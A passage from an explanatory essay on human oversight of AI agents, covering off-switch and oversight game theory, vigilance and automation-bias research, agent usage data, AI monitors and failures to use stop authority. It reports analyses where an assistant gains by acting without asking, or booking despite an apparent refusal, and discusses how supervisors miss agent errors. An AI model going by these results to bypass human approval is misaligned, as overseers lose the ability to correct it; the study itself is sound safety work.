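An agent can also go wrong by leaving out something the human cares about. According to *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a robot whose model of a person's preferences is missing features obeys her less than it should, while one with irrelevant extra features obeys more, so including too many features is the safer mistake. For example, a booking agent that considers only price and travel time can't explain why a traveller would turn down a cheap, fast flight because of her bad back, so it may treat her refusal as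 an error.

The game further assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The code works on either the old or the new version of her operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely:

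| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | +3 | −5 (her computer crashes) |
| User has the new version | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has. The operator's best policy is to approve if she has the new version and refuse if she has the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant should therefore sometimes act without asking her, even though she judges perfectly and both want the same thing.

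This result depends on how little the question conveys. If the assistant says which code it has, she can approve exactly the two good combinations, and asking every time is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed. A watch officer's contact report is similar, since it gives the captain the facts as well as the request. But in some of Garber and colleagues' examples, giving the human more information or allowing a short message leads the best-performing agent to defer less.

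The agent may also misunderstand the answer. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant called Rob that is fairly sure its owner, Alice, will like a hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to +90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Rob always understands her. Because asking adds at most 0.5, Rob does better to book without asking if it mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time. Above that rate, booking is better on average even when Alice seems to have refused.

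Neth also doubts that agents will always value information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid evidence that could mislead it, and an agent that can't be sure it will reason correctly from the human's answer may sometimes do better not to hear it. Neth concedes that current AI models aren't obviously designed to follow the decision rules in these arguments, which weakens the objection and the original proof equally.

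Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their game, which is that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. An agent that could also read her old emails might do better to disable the switch, read them, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what else the agent can find out, as well as on how well it judges its own uncertainty.

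The Off-Switch Game is therefore more useful as a list of design requirements than as a prediction of how real agents will behave. A designer needs an agent whose confidence is justified, a supervisor whose judgement is better than chance, and questions that take little time and effort and include the relevant facts. She also needs a stop that works when the agent doesn't ask for help.

### The Oversight Game

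*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models how closely a human supervises an agent that makes a long series of decisions. Overman and Bayati leave the trained agent unchanged and add a control layer around it. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the control layer either plays, which means carrying out the proposal, or asks for help. At the same moment, the human chooses to trust or to oversee.

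| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The proposal goes ahead | The human keeps it, replaces it or shuts the agent down |

The game's most important rule, shown in the top row, is that the human can't override the agent unless it asks, even if she is watching. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what leads an agent to ask when nobody can force it to. A captain, by contrast, can take the conn whether or not the officer has called.

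The main result, the local alignment theorem, needs two conditions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, meaning it has a shared score such that when either side changes its own behaviour, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the score does. The second, the ask-burden assumption, is that apart from the shared score, the human is no worse off when the agent acts alone than when it asks. This is true if questions only take up the human's time. It could fail for a captain who wants calls from a new officer partly to find out how he thinks, if the shared score leaves out what she learns.

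Under these conditions, if the agent does at least as well by playing at some step as by asking, the human does at least as well too. The proof splits each side's payoff into two parts:

- agent's payoff = shared score + a part that depends only on the human's behaviour
- human's payoff = shared score + a part that depends only on the agent's behaviour

When the agent switches from asking to playing, the human's behaviour stays the same, so the second part of the agent's payoff doesn't change. So if the agent is no worse off, the shared score has not fallen. The second part of the human's payoff has not fallen either, because of the ask-burden assumption, so her total payoff has not fallen.

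The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same payoff. The theorem then becomes obvious, because anything better for one is better for the other. Overman and Bayati use a payoff that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and a small one for each question and each act of oversight. They prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, the safe pair with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither side can reduce the smaller penalties on its own without giving up safety. This assumes that the designer has listed the unsafe actions correctly. The agent isn't penalized for a harm missing from the list, so it has no reason to ask about it.

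The guarantee weakens quickly if the human's and the agent's payoffs differ. If each payoff is within κ of a common payoff at every step, the human can lose up to 4κ / (1 − γ) when the agent stops asking at one step. Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. With κ at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, the bound is 200, four times the penalty for an unsafe action in the paper's experiment. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

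Asking can also make the agent worse at its job, because a cautious human may replace a good action with a poor one. If each correction lowers the expected value of the task by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε / (1 − γ), which is the sum of a loss of ε at every step, with each later step discounted by a further factor of γ. When γ is 0.99, the limit is 100ε. If the human can correct the agent only by shutting it down, this bound applies only when stopping is nearly as good as carrying on.

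### Testing the game

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10-by-12 grid. They trained an agent to cross it efficiently, then put lava on three stretches of its route. The agent had never encountered lava and would have walked straight through it. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so overseeing meant replacing the agent's move with a random safe one. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

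Both sides then learned by trial and error. Within 2,500 rounds, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%. The simulated human helped even though it was worse at the task than the agent. Answering questions at more than a quarter of all steps would still be far too much for a busy person, although lava blocks an unusually large part of this small map.

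In a variation, the human's penalty for overseeing was ten times the agent's penalty for asking. The agent then asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw only about 32%, but they still avoided the lava.

The larger test used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a collection of tasks in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user giving a party tells the assistant to give everyone she invited by email access to her smart lock from 8 p.m. She hasn't said which emails count as invitations or when the access should end. Asking only at those two points scores about +21. Never asking scores −32, because strangers may get in or guests may keep permanent access. Asking at every step scores about −18, because each question and each review takes 3 points off the score.

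One copy of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and another copy played the human. Overman and Bayati trained them separately on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Averaged over ten training runs, the results were:

| | Start of training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks at risky steps | about 85% | 99.4% |
| Agent asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees at risky steps | about 85% | 99.8% |
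| "Human" oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |

Because the agent asks fewer needless questions, the remaining ones are much more informative. In a job with two risky steps and eight safe ones, about a third of its questions would have concerned a risky step at the start of training, compared with about 86% afterwards.

These figures are a poor guide to how the arrangement would work with a person. The model playing the human never got tired or distracted. It also started as the same model as the agent and read nearly the same description of each step, so the two could agree on what looked risky more easily than a person and a machine could. The agent's instructions were to ask when a task was ambiguous, risky or irreversible, and the descriptions of risky steps could mention what was missing, as in "no end time". The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to apply a rule about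 asking without overusing it, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent would notice a danger nobody had hinted at.

Even after training, the agent failed to ask for help at about six risky steps in a thousand, and nobody could stop it under the rules of the game. A real supervisor should keep the ability to intervene without being asked.

### When the supervisor ignores the question

In the Oversight Game, the agent and the human know the same facts. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), only the agent knows whether its proposal is dangerous, and only the human knows how much she cares about the possible outcomes.

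Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the grab will probably bring down the stack. The supervisor on the floor (whom Tong calls the operator) can't see this. She knows only that 30% of such proposals are hazardous. A grab is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she estimates:

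- value of letting the robot proceed = 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

She would therefore let it proceed. If she regards the robot's questions as routine, she will approve the grab even when it asks. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls. Neither side has made a mistake, given what it expects of the other.

The outcome changes if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The supervisor then infers from the question alone that the shelf is unsafe, and she stops the grab. The robot can't be sure that she would want to stop, because some supervisors care more about speed. Asking is worthwhile if the probability that she would want to stop is above 100/840, or about 12%. Tong sets this probability at 50%, which makes the shared understanding worth an average of 96 per proposal.

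The questions don't have to be very reliable for this to work. The harm comes from giving them no weight at all. She would stop the grab if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%, only slightly more than the 30% she starts with. Even if the robot asked about every damaged shelf and also about 80% of the sound ones, a question would raise her estimate to about 35%, enough for her to stop the grab.

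Over many rounds, she may learn to take the robot's questions seriously. She could learn from accidents, because a damaged bracket makes the robot drop something or topple the stack 90% of the time and a sound one never does, but this means letting harmful accidents happen. The robot could instead keep asking about hazards, even though she approves the first grab anyway, so that she acts on its questions from the next round. Tong shows that this is better than never asking if the chance that she would want to stop is above a slightly higher threshold, 12% divided by the discount factor. He leaves open how best to combine the two approaches.

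In this model, the robot asks its question without words. A real robot could report that the bracket has collapsed, so the operator wouldn't have to infer anything. But explanations don't always help. Tong also describes a chief executive without technical training whose coding agent finds a timing bug that a proposed change would expose. She may not be able to assess the bug, but she can learn from experience that the agent raises an alarm only when something is wrong.

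### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic has compared how often Claude Code stops to ask for clarification with how often its users interrupt it. The comparison covers 500,000 interactive sessions, according to a repost by MarketNews. On the most complex goals, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, as the software company Cosmic reports. Both rates rise with complexity, but the agent's rises faster. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists the most common reasons:

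| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
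| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Anthropic regards these pauses as an important safety mechanism. They are a good sign, because an agent that never recognised its own uncertainty would not ask more on harder tasks. But only about one pause in nine was a request for approval before acting. Most of the others probably improved the work more than they prevented harm.

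The comparison also leaves out the questions that Claude Code should have asked and didn't. Nearly a third of the interruptions supplied context or corrections, some of which the agent could have asked for. A low interruption rate is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that little went wrong or that users weren't looking. Much can depend on a single question about missing credentials, which account for 12% of Claude Code's pauses. The PocketOS deletion began with a credentials problem.

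The agent's questions matter most when there is little human supervision. Among developers who connect to Anthropic's models directly, 87% of actions in simple tasks have some form of human oversight, compared with only 67% in complex ones. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. These figures predate auto mode, so the balance between questions and interruptions may have changed.

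To judge whether her agent asks for help at the right moments, a supervisor needs to know what share of its questions were worth asking and at what share of risky steps it asked. The first is easy to measure because she sees every question. The second is harder because she has to review steps where the agent said nothing. Suppose an agent asks ten questions in a day, nine of them useful, but passes over 20 other steps that called for a question. Then 90% of its questions were worth asking, but it asked at only nine of the 29 steps where it should have.

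## Keeping the supervisor able to notice danger

An agent that asks at only nine of 29 risky steps leaves its supervisor to notice the other 20. Britain's Royal Air Force had a similar problem during the Second World War, when its radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for the small blips that German submarines made. The observers were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The air force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth took it on.

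### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth, who first published his results in 1948, replaced the radar screen with a kind of clock. Its hand normally moved one step at a time, but about 12 times in each half-hour it jumped two. The person watching had to press a button each time it did. A session usually lasted two hours, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Many later experiments found the same decline. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

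People miss more signals the longer they watch for them, but they still catch many. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), which covers 75 years of research on this decline, reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, people caught about 85% of signals at first and about 75% by the end. In the other two, they fell from around 70% to just above 50%. But these people had about 30 signals an hour to find, and people catch a smaller share when signals are rarer. If an AI agent takes 400 actions a day and one in a thousand is dangerous, its supervisor has one dangerous action to find every two and a half days on average.

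Psychologists disagree about what exactly declines. In the two-errors model, a watcher might get worse at telling signals from the background, or she might raise her cut-off. False alarms fall in many experiments, so a higher cut-off is probably part of the answer, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. People may also stop looking for a while, as when they daydream. This is hard to distinguish from a higher cut-off because it also reduces false alarms.

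Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive, as a manager does when she tells her staff to watch the agent more carefully, made no difference to the decline in their vigilance. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline.

### Missing, believing and losing track

Declining vigilance is only one reason a supervisor misses a danger. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. This bias doesn't depend on tiredness, so it can affect even the first decision of the day. A supervisor can also lose her understanding of the situation because the machine has been doing the work, so she no longer knows what state things are in or what a warning means.

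Suppose a supervisor is overseeing an agent that is moving customer records to a new database. In the second hour, a warning appears that some records don't match. If her vigilance has declined, she doesn't notice it. If automation bias is the problem, she reads the warning but believes the agent's note that the mismatch is harmless. If she has lost track of the work, she may doubt the note but not know which database customers are now using, so she can't tell whether stopping the agent would protect the records or leave them split between the two databases.

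A break would help her notice the warning but not identify the live database. To reduce automation bias, she could read the warning before the agent's note. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research on anchoring, which finds that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people with the tasks they are least able to do. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, and her "operator" is the person in the control room, called the supervisor here.

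Her argument starts with a designer who considers people unreliable and automates whatever he can. That leaves the supervisor to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Mackworth's volunteers were bad at watching. The supervisor also can't check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the company installed it to decide faster and on more information than a person can. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

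Taking over is harder still, because something has usually gone wrong by then and the supervisor needs more skill than in normal running, but she has had less practice. She also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, much as a naval officer comes up half an hour before taking the watch. A supervisor who takes over because of a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

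Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank has a slow leak, the controller keeps refilling it, and the level looks normal until the leak outpaces the pump. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A coding agent that quietly works around an error can hide a fault in a similar way.

Supervisors of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Bainbridge also noticed that the first generation of supervisors had run their plants by hand and still relied on those skills, which their successors would not have. Programmers may be losing skills in a similar way. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) quotes a person interviewed about everyday AI use who said their coding skills were "getting rusty".

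Bainbridge argues from examples, not an experiment, and some of her claims are too strong. She wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In the laboratory results above, people still caught at least half of the signals after half an hour. Whether that counts as effective depends on how much harm a missed signal would do.

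### The Volvo test-track study

When a car steers and controls its own speed, it is the operator and the driver is its supervisor. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road, and the drivers had to act because the automation would not.

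Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed. *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a Volvo Cars presentation (Ljung Aust, 2020), gives the same figures. The drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and explicit instructions had explained the system's limits, but neither prevented the crashes.

The drivers saw the danger, so declining vigilance can't explain this. They apparently expected the car to deal with it. Some may also have thought that hitting a garbage bag was harmless, or that nobody would let them hit a real car on a test track, so the rate on public roads could be different. With only 76 drivers, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

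In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people supervising the automation began to respond to hazards later than people driving by hand, and had less time left before a collision.

The drivers did much better when the car alerted them to take over. In related experiments, an automated driving function gave this alert before the same event, and none of the drivers crashed. This works only if the car can detect beforehand that the driver will have to take over.

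### Reviewing an agent's work

Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether people notice mistakes in an AI agent's work. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each do six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the built-in checks in two, and passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements in the other two. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

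Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% |
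| Intermediate | 23 | 39% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57% |

Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, but this result fits Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need to know the work itself. Using an agent often doesn't seem to teach them the work.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but 11 cases from six people are too few to show how quickly alertness fades.

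People also miss errors outside programming. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology company to work with a web-browsing agent. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. The person and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

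Approving actions one at a time can cause approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic gave this as a reason for building auto mode, at a time when users were accepting 93% of requests. The testers who let most of the plainly dangerous commands through are better evidence of fatigue than the acceptance rate. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approves requests without much thought because they are rushing to finish something, and several others skip the agent's displayed reasoning because there is too much of it.

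*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that asking reviewers about more actions can make a system less safe. Like the earlier comparison of full and sorted review, this conclusion comes from a model rather than from observing people. The paper also reports that reviewers of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately about which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means full agreement. Some apparent misses may therefore be differences of opinion.

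*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for human review that can't keep up with the agents, and warns that it can set in long before any particular failure gets through. The problem can stay hidden during that time because a company whose reviewers have stopped reading looks just like one whose agents make no mistakes.

### What experienced Claude Code users do

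Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that full auto-approval rises gradually with experience, from about 20% of sessions in a user's first 50 to over 40% by around her 750th. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

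Anthropic's interpretation is that people learn to supervise better. On this view, experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, so their attention goes where it is useful.

These figures also fit growing complacency. A user who approves each command can refuse a bad one at the prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once she turns on auto-approval, she can object only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if she objected less often. The two figures are averages across users, so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt.

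The increase also depends on counting by turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the agent takes about five actions per prompt when the user seems to be a novice at the task and about 12 when she seems to be an expert. If new and experienced Claude Code users differed by as much, the rates would be:

- new users: 5 interruptions per 100 turns ÷ 5 actions per turn = 1 per 100 actions
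- experienced users: 9 interruptions per 100 turns ÷ 12 actions per turn = 0.75 per 100 actions

Interruptions per action would then have fallen by a quarter. This is only a rough illustration, because knowing a subject differs from having used the tool for a long time, but it shows that the choice of unit could reverse the trend. The Decoder was already more sceptical than Anthropic, and reported that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

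Anthropic gives further reasons for caution. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings at the time required new users to approve each action, so part of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their taste. Software is unusually easy to test and review, so the pattern may be different in law or medicine.

Interruptions are a narrow measure of supervision, since many of them have nothing to do with danger. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed it afterwards. Someone who does these things well may have little reason to interrupt.

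The most useful figure would be the share of dangerous actions that users at each level of experience stop in time. Anthropic could measure it by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in the sessions of consenting users. If experienced users supervise better, they should catch at least as many of these as new users do, and their interruptions should cluster around risky steps. If they have become complacent, they should catch fewer or catch them later. Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time on tasks of similar difficulty, because careless users may give up the tool early or cautious ones may never turn on auto-approval. Until someone publishes such data, the usage figures fit both explanations.

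### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle fan-out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich give a simple formula for it based on neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly the time a person needs to deal with the robot.

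- fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

If a coding agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of its supervisor's time, the fan-out is 15 / 3, or five agents. By the time she has dealt with the fifth, the first needs her again. Changing the assumptions changes the answer considerably:

| Situation | Minutes alone | Minutes of attention | Fan-out |
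|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| She needs a minute to remember what each agent was doing | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| The agent can work alone for twice as long | 24 | 3 | 9 |
| She spends half as long checking | 12 | 1.5 | 9 |

The last two rows have the same fan-out, but in one the agent has improved and in the other the supervisor has cut corners. A company that judges its staff by how many agents they run will reward both equally.

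The formula also leaves the supervisor no spare time. At a fan-out of five, each agent needs her a fifth of the time. If they need her at random moments, the chance that at least one of the other four needs her while she is busy with one is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). With three such agents, the chance is 36%. In ordinary work, the waiting agent only sits idle for a few minutes. But if the agent keeps working while it waits, she may reach it too late to prevent harm.

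Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can seem to be doing well because it is moving quickly towards its target, even as it heads into a dead end. Similarly, code can pass its checks but break a requirement. A supervisor who goes by apparent progress will overestimate how long she can leave the agent alone.

Later researchers have refined the estimate. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the limit depends on how much the two times vary and on the order in which the person attends to the robots. The largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out. That result is about how much work gets done, and a team chosen for safety may have to be smaller. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report that their new model, which takes more account of the human, is more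 accurate than models based on neglect time. The basic formula is best used as a first guess, which a supervisor can check by measuring how many errors she misses as she adds agents.

### Which remedies work

Shorter watches have been studied the longest. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance, and *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. A supervisor who has to watch a screen should therefore hand over or do something else at least every half-hour. But a break only restores her initial performance, and people in two of the three laboratories missed almost a third of the signals even when fresh. Breaks also don't reduce automation bias, and a replacement who hasn't followed the work may lack some understanding of the situation.

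Planting test errors makes signals more common, and people catch a larger share of signals when they are common. People who train with frequent signals continue to do better after the signals become rare. Part of the improvement comes from people needing less evidence before they respond, so needless stops also increase. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because the person would stop trusting it. A company can avoid some of this distrust by telling supervisors that it plants errors and revealing each one afterwards, so that nobody blames the agent for it.

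Revealing the errors also gives supervisors feedback. In the programming experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before they did the other three. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since no comparison group went without the results. If alertness does fade after one uneventful task, planting an error once a month would do little to maintain it, but could still help measure how much supervisors catch.

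Giving the supervisor something to do helps only if the task makes her think about what could be wrong. Plants used to make staff write down instrument readings, but Bainbridge noted that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Keeping the Volvo drivers' hands on the wheel had the same weakness. Bainbridge suggested that people run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. This should preserve skills and understanding, but she had no trial to support it.

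Someone reviewing code might usefully write a test before looking at what the agent produced, but the test has to be able to reveal the error. In one of the programming tasks, the agent had to add up a member's charges, treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. A test that contains only approved charges will pass whether or not the code handles refunds correctly. Managers should also be wary of measuring supervision by activity. Participants who resolved a silent defect spent 62% of their time not typing, probably because they were reading and thinking, while those who missed it spent 43%.

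Better summaries save time but may not improve judgement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and links each to the relevant step. They tested it on 12 people, who judged 96 answers in all, half with this display and half with another.

| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
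| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The middle row follows from the published averages. The new display didn't help people catch any more wrong answers. Accuracy rose slightly only because they no longer rejected two correct ones. They were also more confident when they were wrong. The green check marks beside the requirements may partly explain this, because the display showed one whenever the agent classified a requirement as met, even if it wasn't. A safer display might leave the boxes empty for the supervisor to fill in, though this study didn't test that.

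AI monitors don't get bored, and the evidence for them is stronger. *ReplayRCA* (2026) had five AI models supervise 87 recorded runs of other agents and measured how much damage their interventions prevented, minus a penalty for false alarms. The two best, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, prevented a net 29.1 and 27.5 points of damage. They also reasoned the most at each check, writing roughly six to nine times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. Four of the five models rarely raised false alarms, but GPT-6 Luna raised them in eight of the 25 runs that were going well. Needless interventions did little harm in this setting, which won't be true everywhere.

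These monitors stepped in themselves, but a monitor that alerts a person also depends on how she responds, and she may learn to ignore it if most of its alarms are false. The alert should sound as well as appear on screen, since people detect signals better when they can both hear and see them. It should also include instructions for what she needs to do, as the car's take-over request did, and the facts she needs to catch up.

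A monitor is also another machine to supervise. Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system stopped working. A person who relies on the alarm is unlikely to notice unless she regularly tests it with an example it should flag.

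## Making sure people use the stop they hold

A supervisor can see an alarm, understand it and still leave the agent running. Breaks and better alerts won't help in that case, because she has already noticed the danger. She may be unsure whether the decision is hers, or expect trouble if she is wrong. Many people at airlines, transit systems and refineries have had clear authority to stop something dangerous and have not used it.

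### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if, by a set height, the aircraft isn't at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land. Such an approach is called unstable, and the pilots must perform a go-around, in which they climb away and try again. They don't need anyone's permission. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) states that about 4% of approaches are unstable and only about 3% of those end in a go-around.

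*Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013) describes research into why pilots continue 97% of unstable approaches instead of going around. Crews who continued thought the risk was small and discussed it less than crews who went around. Many pilots considered the criteria for a stable approach too strict for everyday flying, and managers seldom did anything about crews who broke them.

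Pilots also learn from experience to continue the landing. Nearly all of those 39 landings end safely, while a captain who goes around burns fuel, arrives late and has to explain the delay. The danger becomes visible only across many flights. The Foundation studied 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft veers off or overruns the runway, and found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them.

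The pilots may be right about the criteria. A go-around carries risks too, as the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* warns, so abandoning all 40 approaches to prevent a very rare accident isn't obviously right. But if the criteria are too strict, airlines should change them. A rule that crews ignore 97% of the time prevents very few bad landings and gets crews used to ignoring rules. Perez notes that the industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

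### The escalator at Davis station

Stopping an escalator to free a trapped person should be a much easier decision. Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone there could have pressed the marked stop button. Perez writes that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. McCluskey died ten days later.

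About 12 people walked past the man in the roughly 18 minutes before someone called the emergency services, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. They had noticed that something was wrong, but either didn't think of the stop button or didn't think it was for them to press. Others may have thought he was drunk. Indifference is probably too simple an explanation, because a study of security-camera footage that Perez cites found that at least one bystander intervenes in nine out of ten public conflicts.

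The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding the public that anyone can press the button, and said the same in a statement quoted in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. In July, the same escalator caught a second rider's clothing. Someone pressed the button within about two minutes, and the rider escaped with a hand injury. The campaign may have helped, but so may the news coverage of McCluskey's death. The circumstances also differed. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person who pressed the button was just ahead of the rider when the accident happened, whereas many of the people who passed McCluskey came across a man already lying there.

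Publicising a stop button also helps pranksters find it, and an abrupt stop can make people fall. For this reason, Washington's transit authority didn't publicise its buttons until an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. It then ordered prominent signs. Under London's rules, anyone who activates an emergency system "without reasonable cause" can instead be fined, which leaves room for honest mistakes. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach. The same habit would help an AI agent's supervisor, who shouldn't have to look for the stop during an emergency.

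### Chevron Richmond: forty people and a leaking pipe

At about 3:50 p.m. on August 6, 2012, a worker at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a puddle under an overhead pipe that was dripping about 40 times a minute. The pipe carried oil at around 640°F, hot enough to catch fire on contact with air, and the crew had no way to isolate the pipe from the rest of the unit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) describes the next two hours in detail.

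Chevron gave every employee Stop Work Authority, the right and responsibility to halt unsafe work. About 40 people gathered at the leak. Inspectors told them that the pipe wall was thick enough to last until 2016, so the group assumed the fault was small and local and decided to strip off the insulation to look. Firefighters first pulled at it from the ground with a hooked pole, which moved the pipe. They then climbed a scaffold and began to remove the outer covering by hand. Vapour came out and the oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them, but the group still decided to keep trying.

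The pipe burst and the oil ignited. The fire endangered 19 workers and sent more than 15,000 residents to hospital, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015).

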